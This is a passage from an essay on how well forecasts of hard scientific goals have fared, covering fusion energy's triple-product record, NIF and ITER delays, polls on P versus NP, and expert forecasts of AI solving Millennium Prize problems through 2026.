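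Hindsight is an even bigger problem, because a programme's failure can be mistaken for proof that an idea was missing. DARPA's planners in 1983 thought vision was nearly ready and mainly needed faster computers. A judgement that an idea was missing is less likely to be circular if people raised the difficulty before the outcome was known, as the vision researchers did when they objected to Kelly's schedule and Arai did when she stopped the Todai project. The 1971 speech programme is a clear exception to any rule that such goals run late.

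### Goals for 2025 and later

A fairer test would sort the goals first and wait for the outcome. Two recent government plans allow this, at least in part.

China's State Council published a national AI plan in July 2017, with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2025 goals were major breakthroughs in the basic theory of AI, world-leading results in some technologies, and a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. The industry goal depended mainly on investment, and official estimates put the industry above that size by 2023. The theory goal depended on new ideas, and although its deadline has passed, there is no agreed way to decide whether China met it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. R1 is good evidence of world-class technology but weaker evidence of a breakthrough in theory, because DeepSeek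 built it from the transformer and reinforcement learning, both established methods.

President Trump launched the US Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, data and laboratories into an AI platform for science. It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 research challenges and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. Those are engineering steps, and completing them on time would be little evidence of how soon the challenges will be solved. The department's larger aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, or by about 2035. That will be hard to score because there is no standard measure of research productivity. Some of the fields it covers, including fusion energy, still lack necessary ideas or proven materials. Forecasters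 have been missing dates in fusion for much longer than in AI.

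## Case history: nuclear fusion

Nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant since the 1950s, and they began predicting when they would succeed almost immediately. Unlike the AI programmes, they have a single number that measures how close each experiment has come to that goal.

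### What a fusion plant has to achieve

Most designs use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse in useful numbers only at temperatures of around 100 million °C or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons, and it would lose its heat at once to any solid container. A tokamak holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. In inertial fusion, lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel fuses before it can fly apart.

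Each reaction produces a neutron, which escapes, and a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can stay behind to heat the plasma. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, to give a useful energy gain. The helium nuclei heat each unit of volume at a rate of n² × r × E/4, where n is the density of fuel nuclei, r is a reaction rate that depends on temperature, and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ, where T is the temperature and τ is the confinement time, a measure of how long the plasma holds its heat. The two rates are equal when:

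n × τ = 12T/(r × E)

Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, n × T × τ, on the left. The right-hand side then depends only on temperature and is lowest at about 160 million °C, where the triple product has to reach roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Above that value, the plasma needs no outside heating, a state called ignition. Real tokamaks need a higher value at the centre of the plasma, because the edge is cooler and impurities radiate energy away.

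A machine can make up for low density with a longer confinement time, but it can't make up for a low temperature. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) gives the example of an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories whose triple product exceeded 10²¹, about what a tokamak needs to break even. Its fuel reached only about 30 million °C, so it was still far from breaking even.

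"Gain" also has several meanings. Fuel gain is the fusion energy divided by the energy that reaches the fuel, and scientific gain is the fusion energy divided by the laser light or heating power that goes into the machine. A plant that sells electricity needs far more than a gain of one on either measure, because its equipment consumes power and its turbines waste more than half of the heat. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, a scientific gain of 10. But according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), it may need another 300 MW of electricity to run. ITER won't have a turbine, but one that converted 35% of the 500 MW into electricity would supply only 175 MW. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2021), Wurzel and Hsu call Lawson's criterion only one of many equally important factors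 in whether a design becomes commercially viable.

### The triple product since 1957

Wurzel and Hsu have compiled published results from dozens of magnetic machines. The table gives a selection, along with their projections for two machines still under construction. The SPARC figure is the product of the three values they list.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
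| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 2023 | JET, Britain (European project) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC, United States | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER, France | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose almost 40,000-fold, doubling about every 20 months. Someone who extended that trend in 1995 would have expected a tokamak to reach ITER's projected value around 2000. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record.

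Farmer and Lafond found that cost trends usually continue, but the technologies they studied had many producers, each making small improvements. Progress in tokamaks, by contrast, came largely from building bigger machines, so a single decision not to build the next one could stop the trend. In JET's last experiments, its operators were testing long pulses and methods for ITER rather than trying to set a record. In 2023 they produced 69 megajoules (MJ) in one pulse, the most of any fusion experiment, at a scientific gain of 0.37.

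### Testing the thirty-year joke

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted a conceptual advance, saying that within two decades "a method will be found" for releasing fusion energy under control. In 1968 the fusion researcher David Rose made a more specific forecast, quoted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. He estimated that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or by about 2003 at the latest.

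Such forecasts led to the joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), the plasma physicist Peter Turchi recalls that when the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away, that after 20 years it was 20 years away, and so on. This matches the age rule that Lipton and Regan applied to P versus NP, under which the median remaining wait equals the time already spent.

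Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. They collected 45 statements published between 1986 and 2022 and fitted a curve to the predicted waits for a first plant that supplies electricity. On this curve, the predicted wait was 19.3 years in about 1993, 28.3 in 2003, 27.8 in 2013 and 17.8 in 2023. They concluded that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

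Adding each wait to the year of its forecast gives an expected date of about 2012 in 1993, 2031 in 2003, and 2041 in both 2013 and 2023. The date therefore slipped by almost thirty years in two decades and did not change in the third. If a forecast is right, the wait should shrink by ten years every decade. In straight-line fits by Takeda and colleagues, the wait shrank by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, and neither trend was statistically significant.

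The data are also poor. About a dozen of the 45 entries only repeat the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. One of these is a 2011 book that sets out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, and the collection counts it as a forecast of 50 years. Takeda and colleagues assumed that writers who repeat a number share the sentiment behind it, which seems doubtful when they are repeating a joke. Some recent entries are company targets, so part of the new optimism may be promotional.

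A few of the actual forecasts can now be checked. In 2005 one author gave 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant, and in 2016 another wrote that commercial fusion electricity was probably 10 years away. Both were wrong. Two earlier articles were right, but they gave only an earliest date. One from 2000 put a first plant at least 25 years away, and one from 2006 put commercial fusion at least 20 years away.

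### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the clearest test of a forecast that names a single date. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays blast material off a capsule in the middle, which drives the fuel inwards. The facility opened in 2009, and the US government's National Ignition Campaign aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough* recounts a 2010 talk in which NIF's director, Ed Moses, went further and said the technology could produce "clean fusion power this decade".

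By July 2012 the laser at the National Ignition Facility had reached its full design energy of 1.8 MJ. Simulations had predicted that the fuel would ignite, but it did not. The pressure at the centre of the fuel reached only about a third to a half of what was needed.

The simulations had underestimated several effects. Small flaws on the capsule grew as it collapsed, and so did the dent left by the thin plastic membrane that held it in place. These disturbances mixed cold capsule material into the hot fuel. Some laser light scattered back out of the cylinder, and crossing beams exchanged energy, so the X-rays pushed harder on some sides of the capsule than on others. The physicists knew about most of these effects in principle, but they could not calculate their combined size, and they could not have measured it with a smaller laser.

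Later progress came from experiments. In 2013 researchers changed the laser pulse so that the capsule collapsed more stably, though with less compression. Fusion then released more energy than the fuel had absorbed, but still less than 1% of the laser energy. The team later switched to diamond capsules and made the implosions more even. In August 2021 a shot released about 1.3 MJ, roughly 70% of the laser energy, but attempts to repeat it that autumn released much less because the capsules had more defects.

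On 5 December 2022, NIF used a thicker capsule and slightly more laser energy, and produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light. This scientific gain of 1.5 met the definition of ignition that the US National Academies had set in 1997. The best of the later shots that Wurzel and Hsu list, from April 2025, produced 8.6 MJ, a gain of 4.13. That output is about 3% of the roughly 300 MJ of electricity the facility uses for each shot, and a power plant would have to fire several times a second.

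Forecasts improved greatly as ignition approached. Before the December 2022 shot, Livermore researchers combined their simulations with data from earlier shots and estimated the chance of ignition at above 70%. In 2009, they had no data from comparable shots.

### Effects that nobody predicted

Early designers of magnetic machines hoped heat would leak out slowly, as particles collided and drifted across the field. But turbulence, a churning of the plasma on many scales, carried heat out many times faster. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fusion* (2024), the failure of "magnetic bottles" to live up to expectations dominated the research for many years. In 1969 the triple product of Princeton's Model C stellarator was about 1/200 that of the Soviet T-3, a rival type of magnetic machine called a tokamak. Princeton soon rebuilt Model C as a tokamak.

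When physicists heated tokamaks with powerful particle beams, the confinement time fell as the heating rose, which threatened to put ignition out of reach. In February 1982 Friedrich Wagner, working on the ASDEX tokamak in Germany, noticed that above a certain heating power the plasma sometimes jumped into a state in which it held its energy about twice as long. No theory had predicted this. Physicists named the state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode, and other tokamaks soon reproduced it. Physicists now explain it mainly by flows near the plasma's edge that tear turbulent eddies apart, but they still rely heavily on measurements from existing machines to predict how much heating a new one will need to enter H-mode.

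ITER's planned gain of 10 depends on H-mode. A planner in 1980 could not have scheduled its discovery, though a forecaster might reasonably have allowed for some unexpected effects. That allowance would also have to cover harmful ones, such as the bursts of heat from the plasma's edge that occur in H-mode and can wear away the wall of a large reactor.

Disruptions are a more serious problem. During a disruption, the plasma loses confinement and dumps its energy on the wall within milliseconds, while the collapsing current puts enormous forces on the structure. Small tokamaks routinely survive this, but a machine the size of ITER could suffer real damage. ITER's engineers plan to fire shattered frozen pellets into the plasma when a disruption begins, to spread the energy more evenly. Nobody has tested that method at ITER's scale.

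### Was it only the money?

Many fusion researchers reply to the joke that governments never paid for the plans behind the forecasts. Their best evidence is a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which set out five funding paths. The plan projected a demonstration plant in 1990 under the most generous path, and in 1993, 1998 and 2005 under the next three. Under the lowest path, with roughly level funding, it projected that no plant would ever be built. By the mid-1980s, US spending had fallen below that path. In 1986 Livermore finished a $372 million magnetic machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, and the government closed it before it ran any experiments.

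The reply is fair but limited. The 1990 date depended on funding that never came, so the planners can't be blamed for the miss. A contributor to Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always 10 years away?* claims more generally that progress will be proportional to resources and funding.

But the record of the machines that governments did fund suggests that money wasn't the only problem. TFTR's designers in the 1970s aimed for break-even, but Physics World notes that neither TFTR nor JET got past it in the 1990s. JET came closest, with a scientific gain of 0.67 in 1997. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and still missed its target date by ten years. The 1976 plan came six years before the discovery of H-mode. On its fastest path, engineers would have had to design the demonstration plant while physicists were still discovering that heating made confinement worse.

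More money would probably have brought a machine like ITER decades earlier, and physicists would have met its problems sooner. The extra money would have been much less likely to produce a working plant by 1990.

Some delays had neither of these causes. ITER's crew installed the first section of the reactor in May 2022 and later had to remove it for repair, according to an ITER press release. Edges that should have fitted together did not, and cooling pipes had cracked. Such faults delay a project by years, but engineers know how to fix them.

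The causes are hard to separate in practice because one leads to another. Turbulence made confinement worse than designers had hoped, so they needed larger machines. Larger machines are harder to build, and their higher cost made governments hesitate. In the late 1990s the United States withdrew from ITER over its cost, and the remaining partners redesigned it at about half the price before the United States returned.

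### ITER, Commonwealth and Helion in late 2026

ITER's first target for producing a plasma was 2018, eight years after construction began. In 2016 its council moved the date to 2025, nine years away. The plan announced in 2024 schedules the first fusion experiments, using deuterium alone, for 2035, eleven years away. Comparing these dates overstates the delay somewhat, because the 2025 target was for a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the 2035 target is for a research programme on a much more complete one. Operation with deuterium and tritium, which matters more, slipped four years, from 2035 to 2039.

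Since then the assembly has gone well. On 25 and 26 November 2026 the crew lowered the seventh of nine reactor sections into place, with less than 5 cm to spare on each side at the tightest points. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule. The last two sections are due by the second quarter of 2027, and all the large parts for the reactor's core have arrived on site, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). With practice, the time needed to assemble one section fell from 18 months to just over six by early 2025.

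Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building SPARC, a much smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to reach a scientific gain above one by 2025. Wurzel and Hsu, drawing on its later announcements, list 2027. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's own blog, Shankland (2026) argues that SPARC will be the next machine after NIF to exceed a gain of one. Lack of money is not an obvious obstacle, since the company had just raised another $1 billion (World Nuclear News, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*, 2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) has also announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, the power plant it plans to build in Virginia in the early 2030s.

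Helion, another American company, has the earliest date for selling electricity. It once said that its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity (more than the machine consumes) as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, for Axios, that the company now aims only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could be any amount. Helion explained that the industry had never defined "net electricity" well.

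Helion's first power plant, Orion, is supposed to supply Microsoft. Helion used to say on its website that the plant would produce electricity by 2028, and now says that it will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. An executive said in the summer that Orion would not reach its full 50 MW in 2028. Construction continues. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that Washington State has granted two licences covering the plant's radioactive materials and emissions.

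The table sorts the remaining work by whether people already know how to do it. The sorting is a judgment, and some entries in the last column may turn out to be easy.

| Project | Next dated goal | Known steps | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Deuterium experiments in 2035, tritium in 2039 | Install the last two sections, align and weld them, fit the inner wall | Control of disruptions at full power, behaviour of a plasma that mostly heats itself |
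| SPARC | Scientific gain above one, projected for 2027 | Finish and test the magnets, assemble and cool the machine | Whether confinement matches the predictions, how the machine handles disruptions and exhaust heat |
| ARC | Power plant in the early 2030s | Buildings, turbines, grid connection | Making enough tritium on site, how long the inner parts survive neutron damage |
| Orion | "Initial operations" in 2028 | Buildings, licences, grid connection | Whether the method can produce more electricity than it uses |

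SPARC's unknowns are comparatively minor because it extends a type of machine that physicists have studied for more than half a century. Helion's method has a much weaker public record. Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets and recovers electricity directly from the expanding plasma. The best triple product that Wurzel and Hsu list for this kind of plasma, from the rival company TAE Technologies, is more than 3,000 times lower than TFTR's. Helion publishes less than its competitors, so its own machines may have achieved a higher one.

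Two physicists challenged Helion's assumptions in papers published in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Axios that the company's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude". He also described himself as on the pessimistic side about fusion companies in general. Helion's design requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably won't in a power plant. The company replies that it can recover electrical energy much more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. A published measurement of net electricity from Polaris would largely resolve the dispute. Until then, Orion's construction schedule is weak evidence of when it will sell power.

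## Polls and forecasting tournaments on mathematical problems

Mathematicians have no measure of how close an open problem is to being solved, so anyone who wants to forecast when it will be solved has to ask people what they think. Fusion physicists, by contrast, can compare each machine's triple product with the value a power plant needs.

In a lecture around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert gave his opinion on how soon three problems would be solved. Constance Reid describes the lecture in her 1970 biography *Hilbert*, relying on Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard it as a young man. Hilbert was encouraged by recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis and hoped to live to see a proof. He thought Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is an integer greater than two, would need entirely new methods, but that the youngest people in the room might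 see it proved. He thought nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with integer coefficients.

Hilbert had the order backwards. Rodion Kuzmin proved the result about 2^√2 in 1930, building on a method that Aleksandr Gelfond had published the year before, and Siegel also found a proof. Andrew Wiles finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open, 51 years after Hilbert's death. The story depends on one listener's memory, but if it is accurate, Hilbert mistook recent partial results on the Riemann hypothesis for a sign that a proof was near.

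### Three polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, began polling his colleagues about P versus NP in 2001. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch 2002) reported 100 replies. He repeated the poll in 2011 and 2018, and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* compares all three. The table gives the year he published each poll's results.

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
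|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| Expected an answer before 2100 | 62 (62%) | 81 (53%) | 84 (66%) |
| Expected it later or never | 17 | 63 | 40 |
| Didn't know or didn't say | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of those with a view who expected it before 2100 | 78% | 56% | 68% |

The last row is a recalculation. It also shows a small slip in the published figures, since 84 of 124 is 68%, not 66%.

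Between the second and third polls, theorists became more hopeful that the problem would be solved this century. This amazed Gasarch, who had seen little or no progress on it in those years. Part of the change may come from the way he asked. People emailed free-form answers to the earlier polls but filled in an online form in 2018, when nobody chose "don't know". Among people who gave a view, the share expecting a solution this century rose by 12 percentage points. The polls did not use random samples, and different people answered each time. With random samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The number who thought the problem would never be solved also rose, from 5 to 11.

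Many of the early predicted dates have passed. In the first poll, 17 of the 79 people who gave an answer expected a solution by the end of 2019. Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the field, said 2012, and Neil Immerman and László Lovász said 2017. Another respondent, Jeff Hirst, recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure".

Every respondent who predicted a solution by 2019 was wrong, but the group as a whole did better. Treated as a single probability distribution, the 79 answers gave a 22% chance of a solution by then, and an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. We can't learn much more from the poll until several more decades have passed.

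Respondents also meant different things by their answers. Peter Shor chose the 2050s in the third poll, but explained that he only meant "not before then", because nobody can see more than 30 years ahead. Clyde Kruskal said 2036 in the first poll and again in the third, so that he could "be wrong only once". In 2002 Stephan Fenner expected that nobody would ever settle the question, and he offered to bet $5,000 that it would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three bets, but the falling stakes suggest that he was less certain about longer periods than the word "never" implies.

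Theorists also disagreed about whether an idea was missing. In the first poll, 36 of the 52 people who commented on technique thought the right technique already existed but nobody had worked out how to apply it. In the second, 63 of 71 expected the solution to need new or hard mathematics, and in the third about 40 of 93 did. Some of the difference between polls probably reflects how Gasarch sorted the free-text answers.

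For the 2019 poll, Gasarch asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three respected experts knocking on their door at three in the morning, saying that someone had settled the problem, and leaving without giving the answer. Respondents then had to guess the answer. Many theorists thought that a proof of P ≠ NP was a long way off, whereas someone could prove P = NP at any time by finding a clever algorithm. Someone who held both views strongly should take sudden news as evidence for P = NP. Only 17 of 89 people switched to P = NP, fewer than Gasarch had expected. Either the others were less sure that a proof of P ≠ NP was distant, or they based their guesses on the three experts' opinions, as several admitted.

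Two respondents to the 2019 poll mentioned AI, which most dated forecasts left out. Ryan Krusinga expected it to bring the solution sooner than people thought. Oliver Friedman predicted that a neural network would find a proof that people could check step by step without any intuition for why it was true. Nobody has settled P versus NP this way, but the 17-million-line computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits his description rather well.

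### Always fifty years away

In 2002 Lance Fortnow gave 2050 as his date for a solution, but added that any guess was meaningless because it might take 5 years or 500. In the 2019 poll he answered, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future."

Fortnow was describing a constant hazard rate, in this case about 2% a year. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate is correct to keep moving the expected date back while the problem remains unsolved. Similar delays are embarrassing for fusion companies because they say they are working through a list of steps. The weakness of assuming a constant rate is that it gives the forecaster no rule for deciding when the rate has changed.

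In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, his reply to the second poll, Aaronson declined to give even a rough date for a solution. He cited Deutsch's argument about unpredictable knowledge and said he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the number of years: "decades, centuries, millennia, who knows?" If he had considered those three equally likely, he would have given about a one-in-three chance of a solution within a century. That forecast would be almost impossible to refute and of little use to a planner. He suggested asking instead whether humans would prove P ≠ NP before they killed themselves off or were overtaken by superintelligent machines.

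By late 2026 Aaronson had changed his mind. On 25 November he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. AI systems had just proved VP ≠ VNP, but another result seems to have shaken him more. OpenAI had found exactly how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size. This required proving that no faster method can exist, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

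Fortnow drew the opposite conclusion. On 4 November he wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but he still believed that P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own. A month later, after the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, he held the same view and told readers in the post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) not to expect AI to settle the question soon.

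Aaronson and Fortnow had seen the same results. Aaronson reasoned from a reference class. Mathematicians had started to solve problems he considered about as hard as P versus NP, so it might be solved too. Fortnow looked for a method that could be extended to P versus NP and couldn't see one. Aaronson's approach can be used when nobody knows the missing idea, but it depends on his having judged the difficulty of the other problems correctly. Neither gave a probability for any particular year, so their forecasts will be hard to score.

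### Asking when AI would do it

Since 2016 AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do various tasks, some of them mathematical. In the 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within about 27 years, or by roughly 2050. (The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.) Their even-odds date for machines proving theorems good enough for a top journal was about five years earlier.

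According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The 2022 survey, one year earlier, had put that date 13 years later, and a forecast that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for long-term planning.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, included a question about an easier goal, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Some of the 169 participants were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July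 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI.

Forecasters can do much better at predicting a running score than the solution of a single problem. At the start of 2025, a survey asked 421 people how AI would perform by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI reports a median forecast of 40% and an actual score of 40.7%. The same people were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test, so their accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. But a score over many problems tends to rise in small steps, much as the work of many engineers averages out in Moore's law. Forecasters can extend that trend, which they can't do for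 a single famous problem because it is either open or solved.

The largest recent effort is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

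Forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less. Profession explained little of this variation, since computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. Optimists stressed that mathematics is easy to check and that AI was improving quickly in competitions. Pessimists thought the problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that existing AI designs could not supply. One pessimist quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems.

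At the historical rates for conjectures, each of the six Millennium problems still open in 2025 would have a 0.6% to 1% chance of being solved in any given year. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one problem would be solved was 17% to 27% by the end of 2030 and 42% to 60% by the end of 2040. The median expert gave nearly the same figures for solutions with substantial help from AI. In effect, the panel expected AI to contribute substantially to solving these problems, but at about the same pace as mathematicians had managed without it.

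### How a superforecaster arrived at 40%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He describes his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Under the question's wording, AI's help would count as substantial only if five specialists agreed that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Mayland thought people might interpret this generously. He took "solved" to mean recognized by the Clay Institute, whose rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by 2027, a solution would have had to be published by the end of 2025. He therefore cut his estimate almost to zero and expected a good Brier score. For the Poincaré conjecture,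 the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, more than seven years passed between publication and the prize.

Mayland then considered base rates. Mathematicians had solved one problem in the 25 years since the prizes were announced, but he estimated that the problems were about 100 years old on average, which made progress look even slower. He wasn't sure how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematical tests, because those tests don't require years of thought about one question.

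A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. In January 2025 Hassabis had said that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was a serious estimate or a boast, and he gave it considerable weight.

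Mayland also ran a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have believed too much hype, or wrongly assumed that a problem people find hard must be hard for a machine. He thought his forecast was more likely to be too low than too high. The median superforecaster gave 20.5% for 2030, about half his figure. He suspected that some of them had never seen Hassabis's remark and that others had given the prize rules more weight than he had.

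The rules can have a large effect on such a number. Counting from September 2025, 20% by the end of 2030 implies a chance of about 4% a year. For someone who allows for the two-year wait, the solution must come by the end of 2028, so 20% implies about 6.5% a year. Two panellists could therefore give the same answer while disagreeing about how fast AI would solve problems. The median of 10% for 2027 is also hard to explain unless many experts ignored the wait or understood "solved" differently.

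### The forecasts and the outcomes of 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

| Forecast | What happened | Does the wording matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, 2025: 10% for a Millennium problem by 2027 | AI solved one in September 2026 | Yes, because of the two-year wait |
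| Metaculus users, mid-2026: median of December 2035 | AI solved one in September 2026 | Yes, because AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof |
| Superforecasters, late 2026: 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of the year | The Riemann hypothesis, 20 November 2026 | Very little |
| Tao, 2026: perhaps 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | No |

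Hassabis's remark was a better guide than the base rates. His date was only about two months too early, although OpenAI reached a solution before his own company announced one. This is one success, and the heads of AI companies make many predictions, so it would be rash to trust all of them equally. But it suggests that people inside a laboratory can have useful evidence that a panel lacks.

The last two forecasts in the table come from *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The superforecasters had already seen AI solve one Millennium problem when they gave 10%. They can't have been counting the two-year wait, which would have made a solution by December impossible. If about three months remained when they answered, 10% corresponds to roughly 34% a year, while five problems at the historical rate of 1% a year each would give about 5% a year.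 So they had raised their estimate well above the historical rate, and we can't tell from one miss whether they were badly wrong or unlucky.

Tao's guess of 2050 was much further off. In March he said that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected link between distant fields. He may have been right, since the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell what new ideas it contains, but he was wrong about how soon such ideas would arrive. Alessandro Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still checking. If it holds up, people were close to a proof anyway, and Tao's guess was too late even without AI.

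Williams notes that prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line, and AI had already proved that none lies more than 3/8 away from it. Previously, mathematicians could rule out only distances of 1/2 or more. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and he woke up to the news. In this case partial progress did mean that a proof was near, whereas Hilbert had been wrong to draw that conclusion a century before.

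Nearly all the forecasts about AI and mathematics were too cautious, but their errors weren't independent. Each forecast depended on how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, so underestimating that pace could make them all too cautious. In Gasarch's first poll, by contrast, every forecast whose date has passed was too early.

### When the wording decides who was right

The LEAP question for 2027 will probably resolve as "no", even though AI has solved two Millennium problems more than a year before the deadline. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. Even if its September release counted as publication, the two-year wait would last until September 2028. On Mayland's reading of the rules, his 2% forecast would then receive a Brier penalty of 0.0004, which is nearly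 perfect, while someone who foresaw the mathematics and gave 90% would receive 0.81. The score would be fair to Mayland, who had read the rules, but it wouldn't help a planner estimate when AI could solve such problems.

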